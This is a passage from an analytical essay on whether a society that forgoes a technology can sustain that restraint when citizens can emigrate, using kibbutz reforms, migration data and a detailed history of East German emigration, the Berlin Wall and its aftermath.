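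In these results, wealth and ideology together account for only 17 percent of the variation in how equal the kibbutzim remained. The debts may also not have been purely a matter of luck, since managers who borrowed recklessly may have driven members away in other ways. A review of *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, Abramitzky's later book, cautions against generalising from the years 1983 to 1995 to a longer period.

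Equal sharing has kept shrinking since. Getz and Goldemberg (2026), who survey the kibbutzim every year for the University of Haifa, counted 26 fully communal ones at the end of 2025. In another seven, veteran members still share while newcomers live under the reformed rules. Getz and Goldemberg regard this as a long transition away from sharing. These 33 kibbutzim make up 12.5 percent of the total. Five years earlier there were 39 communal kibbutzim, and four of the remaining 33 have already decided to change.

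Free exit alone can't explain the kibbutz reforms, because members had been free to leave for more than seventy years before the reforms began. But in the 1980s, many kibbutzim lost the wealth that had made staying worthwhile. An opponent of restraint could still reasonably say that seven out of eight of these voluntary societies gave up their founding rule once their best workers had somewhere better to go.

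Equal pay is also especially hard to maintain when people are free to leave, because it takes the most from those who could earn the most elsewhere. A technology ban might instead lower everyone's income by a similar proportion. Amish communities, which restrict technology and let members leave, are a closer comparison in that respect.

### Most people stay where they are

The main objection to the second step is that people rarely move abroad, even for much higher pay. The International Organization for Migration's *World Migration Report 2026* puts the number of people living outside their country of birth at 304 million in mid-2024, or 3.7 percent of the world's population. According to the United Nations, the share was 2.9 percent in 1990, so it has risen by less than one percentage point, although average incomes in the richest countries are still many times those in the poorest.

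Far more people say they would like to go. The polling company Gallup asks adults around the world whether, ideally, they would move permanently to another country if they had the opportunity. *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* (Ray and Pugliese, 2026) reports that 15 percent said yes in 2025, which comes to about 900 million people. In sub-Saharan Africa the figure was 33 percent.

In *How Migration Could Reshape Populations and Labor Forces*, Ray and Pugliese calculate that if everyone could act on these wishes, 15 countries would lose at least half of their people aged 15 to 29, after counting those who would move in. Sierra Leone would lose 81 percent. Honduras, Ghana and Togo are among the countries that would lose the largest shares of their college graduates, in some cases about half.

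Entry rules abroad explain part of the gap between how many people wish to move and how many do. Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2019), in *The Place Premium*, compared the wages of immigrants in the United States with those of workers in their 42 home countries. They estimate that for low-skilled men, the barriers to working in the United States are equivalent to an average cost of more than $13,700 a year. In the decision rule, this amount adds to C. Distance and language are barriers too, but an earlier version of the study tried to isolate the effect of policy and ranked it among the largest price distortions in any global market. The low worldwide figure therefore partly reflects how many people rich countries turn away, and is a weaker guide to how many would leave a restraining society if its neighbours welcomed them.

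The European Union shows what happens without those rules, since its citizens may live and work in any member country. The European Commission's *Annual report on intra-EU labour mobility* (2026) covers people aged 20 to 64. According to a summary by Sweden's employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen (2026), 3.9 percent of EU citizens, or about 10.1 million people, have moved, and around 759,000 moved back home. Yet 21 percent of adults in the EU tell Gallup they would like to emigrate. Some of them want to go to countries outside the union, which can still refuse them, but Spain is the most popular destination, so many could move without permission and haven't. Gallup's question leaves out the cost of moving and much of what people would miss, which together make up most of C + S.

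For a restraining society, the European figure is a better guide than the worldwide one. A society that could develop a powerful technology but chooses not to is probably rich, and the International Organization for Migration finds that legal routes are widening mainly for people from richer countries. The imagined country could cope with losing 3.9 percent of its taxpayers. That would be 195,000 people, and each remaining taxpayer's share of the fixed costs would rise by about $400 a year.

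But the European average probably understates the outflow to expect, because it includes Danes and Dutch people, who have little to gain financially by moving within the union. Romania, Poland and Italy supply the most movers, and a country whose neighbour had pulled far ahead would resemble Romania more than Denmark. Even if a restraining society started out rich, a d of 2 points could open a gap that large within a few decades.

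Losing skilled people may also do less damage than the tipping example implies. In *From Root Causes to Shared Gains*, Clemens (2025) reviews recent research and concludes that skilled emigration can bring the country of origin a net gain in the long run. Emigrants send money home, for instance, and some return with savings and new skills. A restraining society would benefit from the money like any other country, but less from the skills, because some of what its engineers learned abroad would be illegal to use at home.

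## East Germany with an open border, 1949 to 1961

East Germany lost about a sixth of its people to West Germany in sixteen years, a far larger share than has moved between countries in the European Union. The zone that the Soviet Union occupied after the Second World War became East Germany, formally the German Democratic Republic, in 1949, under a communist party led by Walter Ulbricht. The American, British and French zones became West Germany. Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, but the Western powers held the western half of the city, and until August 1961 an East German could get there by city train.

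### How many people left

About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and the closing of the border in August 1961, according to GHDI, an online collection of documents on German history. That is roughly 225,000 a year, or 12 per thousand residents. In the peak year, 1953, around 330,000 left, or about 18 per thousand, a higher rate than Ireland's in the late 1950s.

Many accounts give a higher total, usually because they start counting earlier. Major (2010), in *Behind the Berlin Wall*, counts 3.5 million from 1945 onwards and explains the sum in a footnote. West German officials registered 2,557,697 people seeking asylum. The East German police recorded 2,458,671 illegal departures and 311,700 legal ones, a total of 2.77 million. The two totals differ by only 8 percent, which is reassuring because the governments were enemies. An estimated 876,200 people had also left the Soviet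 zone between 1945 and 1949. Adding these departures gives 3.4 million on the western count and 3.6 million on the eastern one.

Cato Institute's *Berlin Wall* puts departures from East Germany at 3.5 million for 1949 to 1961, but that figure appears to cover a longer period. AICGS's *The Berlin Wall* (2021), by the historian Hope Harrison, gives more than 3 million since 1949. In June 1961, Time magazine reported some 4 million since 1945. None of these totals subtracts the roughly half million people who moved from west to east, many of them returning refugees. The net loss since 1945, which better measures how far the population was depleted, was therefore about 3 million.

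According to Major, emigration was very heavy in the first half of 1953, eased until 1955, stayed high through 1957 and reached its lowest level in 1959. It rose again in 1960. By the summer of 1961 an estimated 1,000 people were leaving every day, an annual rate of 21 per thousand inhabitants.

### Who they were

GHDI's *Occupational Breakdown of Refugee Movement in Percentages (1952–1961)* reproduces West German government figures. The main groups, as percentages of all refugees, were:

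| Group | 1952–57 | 1958 | 1960 | January–June 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and manufacturing | 20.7 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| Trade and commerce | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| Farming | 7.6 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Household work, medical services, hygiene | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Technical fields | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Intellectual and artistic fields | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| University students | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
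| Children and school pupils | 21.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| Housewives | 11.9 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Pensioners | 4.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 |

Factory workers and children were the largest groups. People in technical fields never reached 3 percent, although their share grew by half.

But even a small percentage of such a large outflow could badly deplete a profession. Time reported that more than 16,000 engineers had left since 1954, along with 16,500 schoolteachers and 912 university teachers. In six years 5,107 doctors, dentists and vets had gone. In 1958 more doctors fled than graduated, according to Major. When the X-ray specialist in Suhl left, everyone in the town who needed an X-ray had to travel to Erfurt. The Charité, East Berlin's leading teaching hospital, lost 140 doctors between 1955 and 1960, almost a quarter of the total. Those who stayed had more work, which made them more likely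 to leave too.

The refugees were also young. Almost three quarters were under 45, and people aged 18 to 24, especially men, made up a far larger share of the refugees than of the population. The Cato Institute reports that the working-age share of East Germany's population fell from 71 to 61 percent by 1960. Emigration caused only part of this fall, since the population was ageing anyway.

It is less clear that the best factory workers left first. East German records list well over half of the engineering workers who left in 1959 and 1960 as unskilled, while more than two thirds of the country's male workers counted as skilled. But many of those who left said they had trained for skilled work and then found only unskilled jobs. One Berlin mechanic's letter of resignation listed stints as a potato carrier, coalman and furniture haulier.

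Members of the ruling party were much less likely to leave. In 1960, 0.3 percent of members left, compared with 1.2 percent of the population. Loyalty probably explains some of the difference, but party careerists could also expect few job offers in an anti-communist country.

### Political, economic and family motives

West German officials accepted that 14.2 percent of the refugees who arrived between 1953 and 1961 had left under political duress. Seventeen percent came only to rejoin their families. If the two groups did not overlap, about two thirds of the refugees belonged to neither, and many of them wanted better pay, housing or prospects.

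The share of refugees who left for political reasons is uncertain. Refugees had a reason to exaggerate persecution, because recognition entitled them to housing benefits and compensation. The officials' test was also narrow, and someone who was simply sick of the regime could fail it. When the polling firm Infratest surveyed refugees with a university education, 85 percent described their flight as political. But Infratest classed only half of the triggers that finally made them leave as political, 28 percent as career-related and 20 percent as family matters.

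East German officials disagreed about why people were leaving. They called leaving *Republikflucht*, "flight from the republic", a word modelled on the German for military desertion. The party leadership blamed Western recruiters, but in a discussion in November 1956, party officials concluded that most of those leaving were emigrating for economic and other reasons rather than fleeing. In January 1961, Ulbricht admitted that 60 percent of departures were due to failings in the government's work.

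Major doubts that anyone can neatly separate politics from economics in a country where the state was both employer and landlord. A physicist at a semiconductor institute bought a refrigerator that soon broke down, and complained about it to a colleague. The colleague told the party secretary, who discussed the physicist's "negative attitude" with others at work. The physicist heard about this, felt threatened and left.

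Changes in policy explain the rises and falls in emigration better than the pay gap does. The share of young men among the refugees jumped in 1955, when the state pressed them to join its armed forces. Academics left in growing numbers after a campaign against "petit-bourgeois" elements at the universities began in 1958. Farmers fled in 1953, and again in the spring of 1960, when party brigades pushed 265,000 of them into collective farms. West Germany was richer throughout the period, and the pay gap can't have jumped for farmers in one particular spring. These people had a reason to leave at once, as an engineer would if a ban made their specialism illegal.

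The open border also helped people who stayed. In *Before the Wall*, Ross (2002) argues that the exodus weakened the regime's authority over everyday affairs, partly because citizens could threaten to leave. Major gives examples from the archives. At the Wolfen paint works, staff with 63 pay claims pending hinted that a West German competitor paid more. Other people demanded flats, university places for their children or permission to travel. These demands succeeded often enough for loyal workers to complain that the surest way to get a flat was to flee and come back.

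This matches Gehlbach's model, in which the freedom to leave improves the terms for people who never use it. Hirschman's simpler idea that departures reduce protest fits less well. Most of the departures of 1953 came before the uprising that June, so leaving and discontent had grown together.

### What the government tried before the Wall

The government fortified the border with West Germany in May 1952, after Stalin told it to treat the line as a dangerous frontier. Border police ploughed a strip ten metres wide so that footprints would show. People needed a permit to enter a five-kilometre zone along the border, and the secret police deported more than 11,000 of its residents. The government also issued only about a tenth as many travel passes as before. But people could still leave through Berlin, and the share of refugees who did so rose from just over 30 percent in 1950 to almost 90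 percent in 1953. Total departures also rose, because Ulbricht began a harsh drive to "construct socialism" two months after the fortification.

In June 1953, under Soviet pressure, the party admitted serious mistakes and offered returning refugees their property and jobs back. Departures fell by 80 percent. The promises can't account for the whole drop, because the uprising followed a week later and the authorities then shut the Berlin boundary for three weeks.

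The party also relaxed the travel rules. East Germans made fewer than 51,000 approved visits to the West in 1952, and 2.8 million in 1957. The Interior Ministry thought the change had calmed the public. But about half of those who left for good between 1954 and 1957 used a visitor's visa, and many then sent their employer a postcard from a West German post office.

East Germany gave professionals special treatment. Doctors got bonuses, research opportunities and holidays in the Soviet Union, and teachers got higher salaries. When a West German university tried to recruit a professor of paediatrics at the Charité, officials offered the professor a large villa and the secret police suggested a Volga car, but the professor left anyway. Workers resented such favours in a state that claimed to belong to them, and policemen joked that they needed a red carpet and a bouquet to deal with educated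 offenders.

Ulbricht also tried to narrow the gap with West Germany. In July 1958 the party promised to overtake it in consumer goods per head by 1961. Industrial output grew quickly at first, but shops ran short of meat, shoes and bath plugs. In 1960 the East German economy grew by 8.2 percent and the West German one by 11.6 percent. The investment meant to keep people at home had left other industries short of resources, so workers sat idle on lower pay and talked of leaving for the West.

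Meanwhile the government had gone back to coercion. From December 1957, people who left for any part of the West, including West Berlin, without permission, or prepared to do so, could be imprisoned for up to three years. The authorities also cut travel permits by more than three quarters. Together these measures reduced the outflow. Departures on a visitor's visa fell by over 90 percent in 1958, and total departures fell that year and the next. However, departures of doctors, teachers and academics rose in 1958, perhaps because they saw the loss of travel as a breach of trust. One man wrote that he would have had no reason to leave if he had been able to visit his family "at regular intervals."

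From May 1960 the police tried to seal Berlin off from the surrounding country. They put squads on trains, confiscated tens of thousands of parcels, recruited ticket clerks as informers and investigated anyone who sold a car. By August 1961 they had detained more than 50,000 people, but about six got through for every one they caught. The secret police concluded that it was impossible to seal the city completely.

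The last measures before the border closed led more people to leave. In early August, East Berlin's council ordered people who lived in the east and worked in West Berlin to register, and another 8,000 to 9,000 people fled. Ulbricht had told a press conference in June that nobody intended to build a wall, which persuaded many East Germans that they should leave soon.

### Why Berlin stayed open so long

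The border in Berlin was hard to close because hundreds of side streets crossed it and the city was East Germany's capital and the centre of its railways. But the main obstacle was diplomatic. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France shared authority over Berlin under their wartime agreements, and a sudden move by one side could have started a war.

East German leaders asked to isolate West Berlin as early as February 1952, and Moscow refused in March 1953. Harrison (2003), in *Driving the Soviets up the Wall*, shows that Soviet leaders told the East Germans to solve their refugee problem some other way. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader by the late 1950s, hoped to use Berlin to win a wider settlement. In November 1958 he demanded that the Western powers leave the city, but he let several deadlines pass without result.

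Ulbricht's strongest argument was the cost of supporting East Germany. He repeatedly asked Moscow for steel, food and credit, and by November 1960 Khrushchev was refusing to subsidise the country from Soviet gold reserves. When Ulbricht asked for Soviet guest workers to fill labour shortages, Khrushchev reportedly replied angrily, "Our workers will not clean your toilets."

On 19 May 1961 the East Germans formally asked Moscow to close the Berlin boundary. In early July the Soviet ambassador still advised that a full closure would be technically and politically difficult. On 25 July President Kennedy said that the United States would fight for West Berlin, and implicitly left the eastern half to the Soviets. The next day Khrushchev told Ulbricht to encircle the city.

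In Moscow on 3 August 1961, Khrushchev gave the other communist leaders three choices: sign a separate peace treaty and risk Western sanctions, close the border, or do nothing and go on paying for East Germany. None of the leaders wanted to pay. East German forces put up barbed wire on the night of 12 to 13 August. The Wilson Center's *East Germans Pressured Soviets to Build the Berlin Wall* reports that they used concrete only once it was clear that the West would not resist.

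Harrison argues that the East Germans pushed a reluctant Soviet Union into building the Wall. Major agrees that the pressure came from East Germany, but is unsure what finally persuaded Khrushchev, who may also have wanted to stop Ulbricht from encroaching on West Berlin. Ulbricht had wanted the border closed for years, so the long delay is not evidence that the East German government preferred milder means.

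### Was the state about to collapse?

The third step of the argument is that an outflow undoes the restraint. Many accounts of East Germany go further and claim that the outflow threatened the country's existence. The Cato Institute writes that if the trends had continued, the country "would cease to exist".

East German planners expected the labour force to shrink by almost 10 percent over their seven-year plan. Major's account in *The Berlin Wall crisis* suggests that they could not even calculate the plan, because they could not predict how many workers they would have in 1965. At the start of 1961, officials warned Moscow that car factories were working half days and that other plants faced closure. *Time* reported that East Germany had scrapped its aircraft industry mainly because it was short of workers.

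But the economy had grown by 8.2 percent the year before and was not about to disappear. Between 1948 and 1961 the population fell from 19.1 to 17.1 million, or by about 154,000 a year. At that rate it would have taken some 55 years to halve. At 1,000 departures a day, ignoring births, deaths and returns, it would have taken about 23 years, and rumours that the border was about to close did much to cause that pace. The shortages also had other causes, including collectivisation and a lack of raw materials. Workers in some factories played cards because no steel had arrived, in the same years that planners complained of a labour shortage.

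Much of the alarming evidence also comes from people with a motive to exaggerate. Ross (2004) points out in *East Germans and the Berlin Wall* that it suited party leaders to make the open border look as damaging as possible. Historians still disagree about the state of the economy in the summer of 1961, but they agree that the open border obstructed the party's main social and political aims. The usual view is that the chance to leave spared East Germans the harshest form of Stalinist policy.

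So the outflow threatened Ulbricht's programme far more than it threatened the state. The government could probably have survived with an open border if it had eased the pressure on farmers and doctors, as it had eased off in 1953, or if its allies had kept paying. The threat to the programme is the one that matters for the argument about restraint, because a technology ban is also a policy that a society can abandon and survive. East Germany therefore gives the third step fair support, because departures made an unpopular policy very hard to continue. It gives the fourth step less support, because the communist leaders had other choices on 3 August and rejected them.

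Estimates of what the outflow cost East Germany differ by a factor of about ten. Major cites a total of 120 billion marks by 1961, which would be 34,000 marks for each of the 3.5 million people who left, or 10 billion marks a year over twelve years. Ulbricht told his allies in March 1961 that West Berlin cost the country more than a billion marks a year.

The two figures probably measure different things. One estimate also puts the yearly labour of the East Germans who worked in West Berlin at a billion marks. A total for the whole exodus could include the cost of training the people who left, the output they would have produced, or both. A measure of the loss to those who stayed would have to subtract what the leavers would have consumed and the value of the flats they vacated, which local housing offices privately welcomed. Prices in a planned economy are also a poor guide to value, so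 the estimates establish only that the loss was large.

### What made the case unusual

East Germans who moved to West Germany already spoke the language, so a doctor from Leipzig could question a patient in Munich without retraining. Many emigrants from a society that gave up a technology would have to learn a new language or take a worse job. The imagined country shares a language with its neighbour, so in this respect it is closer to East Germany than most real countries would be.

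West Germany regarded East Germans as its own citizens. According to Stiftung Berliner Mauer's *Flight & Division*, refugees could enter easily but had to go through a reception procedure. Between 1949 and 1951 officials rejected more applicants than they accepted, and many of those rejected stayed in West Berlin without permission to live there. By the mid-1950s, however, West German industry needed workers, and there was compensation for people who had lost homes further east in the war. No foreign government owes the citizens of a restraining society anything similar. Only the few specialists a foreign government wants could expect such a welcome, so this difference limits the analogy much more for depletion than for relocation.

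People could cross for the price of a train ticket. One doctor drove to West Berlin on 126 Sundays and posted the family's belongings to Nuremberg in 465 parcels before leaving. By 1961, about 63,000 people lived in the east and worked in West Berlin, where they could try out the West while paying low rents at home. In the decision rule, C was close to zero for people near Berlin. A restraining society surrounded by sea, or bordered by countries with ordinary visa rules, would lose fewer people at the same pay gap.

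S, the value people placed on staying, was probably low too. About 4 million refugees from Germany's lost eastern territories made up 23 percent of the population in 1950, and many had few ties to the districts where they had settled. Those districts sometimes lost people at three times the national rate.

East Germans had also never freely elected their government and could not vote out a policy they hated. In a democracy, opponents of a ban can campaign for repeal, which gives them a reason to stay, and the ban's supporters have chosen the rule they live under. But this doesn't fully protect a democracy from the second step. Many East Germans left for better pay, and higher wages abroad would attract people from a democracy too.

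All these differences suggest that a restraining society would lose fewer people than East Germany did at the same pay gap. But a larger gap could outweigh them. East Germany's economy was growing fast and the country was trying to catch up, while a society that gave up a technology used in most industries might fall further behind each year.

East Germany also provides little evidence about relocation. Time reported that 17 leading engineers at a hydraulic-equipment plant in Saxony left together and took all the blueprints. The plant suffered badly, but West Germany already made machinery, and the East German government was not trying to eliminate hydraulic equipment worldwide.

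## What closing the border achieved and cost, 1961 to 1989

Departures from East Germany fell by more than four fifths after the government closed the border in Berlin. About 225,000 people a year had left since 1949. Michel, Miller and Peters report in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (2023) that the state let out roughly 25,000 people a year from 1962 to 1988, and that illegal departures were less than a fifth of that number. In a country of 17 million, the two groups together came to under 2 people per thousand a year, compared with 12 before the closure.

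The Wall worked as a defence against depletion. If the old rate had continued, nearly 200,000 more people would have left each year. For the first two decades the state gave permission to leave mainly to pensioners and to sick or disabled people, so it lost even fewer workers than the totals suggest. The 63,000 East Germans who had worked in West Berlin also had to find jobs at home.

### What the government did with the time

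In January 1962, five months after closing the border, East Germany introduced conscription. It had held off while young men could avoid a call-up by leaving through West Berlin.

Ulbricht also began an economic reform in 1963, the New Economic System, which gave factory managers more control over production and tied bonuses to profit. With the border closed, planners could now estimate how many workers they would have in a few years. But the party dropped most of the reform around 1970. The closed border probably made this easier, since dissatisfied workers could no longer leave.

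Tietzel and Weber (1994), in *The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall*, argue that the government could not have suppressed opposition effectively without forbidding exit. This matches Gehlbach's model, in which leaders do best by restricting both opposition and exit.

According to Crooked Timber's *East German history* (2024), the historian Katja Hoyer argues that people who could no longer emigrate got on with their lives, that conditions eased from the 1960s, and that there was a surprising amount of disagreement for what was in effect a one-party state. This milder picture is compatible with Tietzel and Weber's argument. A government can be gentler once most people have given up both leaving and protesting, and it can still punish the few who haven't.

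Schoppa's theory that people organise when they cannot leave fits most of this period poorly. East Germans had almost no way out, yet for nearly three decades very few of them protested in public. The danger of protesting seems to have mattered more than the lack of an exit.

### Deaths, prisoners and paperwork

The Berlin Wall Foundation counts at least 140 people who died at the Wall between 1961 and 1989, about a hundred of them while trying to escape. In 2017 researchers at the Free University of Berlin counted another 327 deaths since 1949 on the long border between East and West Germany, but other historians dispute many of those cases.

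Far more people went to prison. Michel and colleagues report that 110,000 East Germans were imprisoned for political crimes between 1960 and 1989, and cite estimates that 40 to 75 percent of them faced charges that included trying to leave. That would be 44,000 to 82,000 people.

Horz and Marbach (2022) studied these prisoners in *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners* to find out whether arrests rose when West Germany offered better economic opportunities. They used a secret government database, begun in 1979, that recorded each prisoner's occupation and most serious offences.

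In their model, a person who tries to leave ends up in prison with probability r. If life abroad is worth E to that person, life at home H and prison A, the person tries to leave when

E − H − r(E − A) > c,

where c is the personal cost of the attempt. Suppose that E is 100, H is 60, A is 0 and r is 30 percent. The left side is then 10, so only people with costs below 10 try. If better jobs abroad raise E to 120, the left side rises to 24 and more people try. To bring it back down to 10, the government would have to catch about 42 percent of them. The model predicts that the government will step up enforcement, and that arrests will rise because more people try and because the police catch a larger share. It doesn't predict whether more or fewer people will get away.

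To test this, Horz and Marbach sorted prisoners into 38 occupational groups and compared arrests in each group with West German job vacancies in the previous quarter. If West Germany ran short of electricians but not of printers, arrests of East German electricians should have risen more than arrests of printers.

Horz and Marbach did find that arrests rose with vacancies. One check in their *Supplementary Materials* compares quarters when an occupation had unusually many vacancies with other quarters. With controls for occupation and date, the quarters with many vacancies had about three to six more arrests, compared with an average of about nine per occupation. But the result almost disappeared when they capped extreme values and did not allow for separate trends in each occupation.

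Most of the prisoners were manual workers. Locksmiths, mechanics and related workers averaged 80 arrests a quarter, while engineers, scientists and technicians together averaged 10 and health workers 6. The state had justified the Wall partly by the need to keep its experts, but it mostly caught manual workers, who had also made up much of the outflow in the 1950s.

Information from the West may have made leaving more attractive. Horz and Marbach also compared 61 counties, some of which could receive West German television. The counties with reception had roughly one and a half to two more exit prisoners a year than those without. But when they left out the larger cities, the difference shrank, and in most versions of the analysis they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

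The main finding for a restraining society is that closing the border does nothing about the gap in living standards that makes people want to leave. If the gap keeps widening, the state has to keep strengthening enforcement just to hold the number of escape attempts steady.

### Letting the troublemakers go

East Germans could also apply for permission to leave. Michel and colleagues examined a random sample of 540 application files from East Berlin, all open at some point in the 1980s. The files, which total more than 20,000 pages, record what each applicant had done, how officials responded and whether the person got out.

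Officials approved 29 percent of first applications. Active opposition to the government, such as protesting or contacting a Western politician, raised an applicant's chance of approval by about 12 percentage points and the chance of surveillance or prison by about 15 points. Applicants with professional jobs were less than half as likely to be approved as those without work. People over 60 were more than twice as likely to get out as younger applicants.

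Michel and colleagues explain the practice of punishing applicants before letting them leave as a way of finding out who was serious. If the state had just let its critics go, everyone who wanted to leave would have pretended to be a critic. Officials first took away applicants' jobs, questioned them or turned down their first request, which discouraged those with milder complaints. People who kept applying were probably the most likely to cause trouble if they stayed. Active opposition helped an applicant much more in later applications than in first ones.

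Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi secret police, had a more practical reason for releasing political prisoners. He told colleagues they were "eating our food". West Germany also paid for the release of some of them.

The sample covers only East Berlin, the most politically sensitive part of the country, and the files contain only what officials chose to record. But they show that the government was still interested in exit as a safety valve after it closed the border. Officials now controlled who could leave, and each decision took a great deal of work. An application could pass from the local council through several levels of the Stasi, and after 1983 Mielke had to approve each successful one.

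A government that bans a technology might be tempted to do the same, letting campaigners for repeal emigrate while refusing to release engineers. This would protect the ban from both its opponents and a shortage of skills. But public support for the ban would then depend partly on the government's choice of who stayed.

### How the safety valve backfired

In 1983 East Germany was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany offered it two loans of a billion marks each on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, also pressed the East German leaders to let more people leave. That September they allowed anyone with family abroad to apply to leave, and many applicants cited distant cousins to qualify.

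Lueders (2025), in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, uses this reform to study what happens after a closed country lets people out. About 65,200 more people left in 1984 and 1985 than would have left at the earlier rate. The government hoped to get rid of criminals and opponents and so reduce the demand for exit. The national figures suggest that demand rose instead:

| Yearly figure | Before the reform | After the reform |
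|---|---|---|
| First applications to leave | 10,300 | 57,600 in 1984 |
| People who emigrated | 32,800 | 74,000 in 1984 |
| People prosecuted for border crimes | 5,000 | 13,200 on average after 1984 |
| Successful illegal crossings, West German count | 3,450 | 5,550 on average, 1984–88 |
| Successful illegal crossings, East German count | 800 | 2,300 on average, 1984–88 |

Other changes in the 1980s could have caused these increases, so Lueders compared counties that had lost many people in 1984 with counties that had lost few. The main source was the state prosecutors' database, which covers eight years between 1976 and 1989.

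In 1985 border crimes fell by about 15 percent in the counties with high emigration, relative to the others, and emigration seemed to be relieving discontent. But from 1987 border crimes rose sharply, and over the whole period after 1984 the estimated increase was more than 200 percent. Petitions about exit visas rose by 51 percent. Ordinary crime fell by 9 percent, but this result disappears when Lueders adjusts for each county's population, while the findings on border crimes remain.

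Lueders offers two explanations. People who had left could help friends and relatives follow. Those who stayed had also learned what worked from the screening that Michel and colleagues describe. They had watched neighbours defy the state and then get permission to leave, so some applicants broke the law on purpose or tied white ribbons to their car aerials.

An internal government report estimated that every permitted exit produced one or two new applicants. Suppose each exit produces k new applicants and officials approve a share p of applications. Each application then leads to p × k more. If k is 1.5 and officials approve 35 percent, the rate for all applications in the East Berlin sample, each application leads to about half of another, and the number of new applications shrinks toward zero. If they approve more than two thirds, each application leads to more than one, and the number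 grows until nobody who wants to leave is left. On these rough numbers, a government could keep the border mostly closed but could not keep it half open for long.

### Why leaving and protest grew together in 1989

Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September 1989, and tens of thousands left that way. Others crowded into the West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw. From 25 September, people in Leipzig demonstrated every Monday for thirteen weeks. Turnout passed 300,000 on 6 November, and the Wall opened three days later.

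Hirschman's theory had mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, and the Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack pointed out that the events contradicted it. Hirschman (1993) largely accepted the point in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* and tried to explain what had been different.

One difference was that people now left in public. Hirschman quotes a Protestant bishop's complaint that the emigrants of 1984 had gone secretly and silently. A quiet departure removes a possible protester, and the neighbours learn very little from it. In 1989 East Germans could watch the exodus on Western television and see how many others were unhappy, and that the government could not stop them leaving.

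The departures also prompted argument among those who stayed. Some demonstrators in Leipzig shouted "We want out", and others answered "We're staying here". Activists told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean "you won't get rid of us", which was a threat to a state that had for years dealt with its critics by sending them west.

Gehlbach's model can also produce this result, because people who have organised can bargain for more when they have a good alternative to staying. With the numbers used earlier, organised members behind a closed border win a policy worth 40. If the border opens and leaving becomes worth 40 to them, they win 60. An exodus that badly hurts the leaders raises this to 67.5. The East German leaders faced both changes within weeks, just as the crowds were growing.

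Finally, they tried the safety valve again. On the night of 9 November, superiors told the commander of one Berlin crossing to let the more aggressive people in the crowd through, with a stamp that would prevent them from coming back, but the crowd was too large for this to work.

*Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) combines police reports, party records and church documents with county figures on emigration and protest. Pfaff argues that the mass exit gave protesters a focal point, an event that let people act at the same time without an organisation to direct them. Pfaff suggests that protest needed a trigger from outside in a state that watched its citizens so closely.

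More emigration did not always lead to more protest, however. According to the blog Holy Disorder (2009), Pfaff found that departures encouraged protest only up to a point. Michel and colleagues also cite evidence that places with higher emigration in the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989. A wave of departures could stir up protest nationally, because news of it reached the whole country, while weakening protest in the towns that lost organisers and friends.

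Imprisonment may also have helped the protests. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, use local data from 1984 to 1989 to argue that it encouraged resistance, because prisoners met other dissidents and later had standing as leaders. The departure of so many former prisoners must have weakened this effect. *Vom 'Stasi-Knast' in den 'Goldenen Westen'?* (2018) used German administrative records and found that 56 percent of the former political prisoners in its sample moved west before unification, compared with 4 percent of other people.

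### Could a freer East Germany have survived?

Hirschman saw East Germany's disappearance as the final penalty for suppressing both exit and voice for so long. This implies that the country might have survived if its government had allowed more of either.

A strong objection is that a liberal East Germany was never possible, and that the state could not have existed without its long suppression. Poland and Hungary could become democracies and keep their national identities. East Germany was one part of a divided nation, next to a larger, richer and freer German state that offered its people citizenship. Socialism was its main reason for existing separately, so its leaders could not give up socialism, or let people choose between the two states, without putting the country itself at risk.

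Later events support the objection. Many of the dissidents who had led calls for reform wanted a better East Germany, but in March 1990 voters chose a conservative coalition that promised rapid unification. The country ceased to exist that October. But the election came after four decades of dictatorship, so it can't show how East Germans would have voted in, say, 1965 after a few years of milder government.

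A society that gives up a technology would usually be in a better position than East Germany. Denmark could ban a technology, openly debate the ban and later repeal it without risking its existence as a country. A country would face East Germany's problem if restraint were the reason it existed, as might be the case for a state founded by people who had left their homes to live without the technology.

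### Preserved, or only postponed?

The Wall kept Ulbricht's system in place for 28 years, longer than many democratic policies last. But it did not stop people from wanting to leave. About 344,000 people moved to West Germany in 1989, slightly more than in 1953, the peak year before the Wall.

The Wall probably explains why East Germany's government collapsed so suddenly better than it explains why it collapsed at all. Communist governments also fell in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia around the same time, without a comparable exodus to set them off. The Soviet Union had protected all four governments but was no longer willing to use force to do so. If Soviet policy had not changed, East Germany might well have kept its border closed into the 1990s.

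The idea of stored-up pressure fits a technology ban better, because the income gap would keep growing while the border was closed. In the imagined country, the gap after 28 years is about $31,000 a year, three times the $10,000 tipping point in the earlier tax example. With an open border, the government would see departures rise for more than a decade before the gap reached the tipping point, and could change course. If it closes the border at the start and reopens it in year 28, it faces the whole gap at once.

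Delay could still be worthwhile if the ban only needs to last until something else changes. A government might expect its neighbours to join the ban within twenty years, or scientists to find a safe form of the technology. The East German leaders similarly hoped that socialism would overtake the West while the border was closed, but they had no plan in case it didn't.

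## Keeping capital at home

East Germany had little private capital to lose, since the state owned almost all the factories. A society that gives up a technology but allows private ownership would have to worry about losing money as well as people, and money can leave faster. An engineer may need months to sell a flat and find work abroad, while a pension fund can sell its shares in an afternoon.

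### A check on rulers or a veto for the rich

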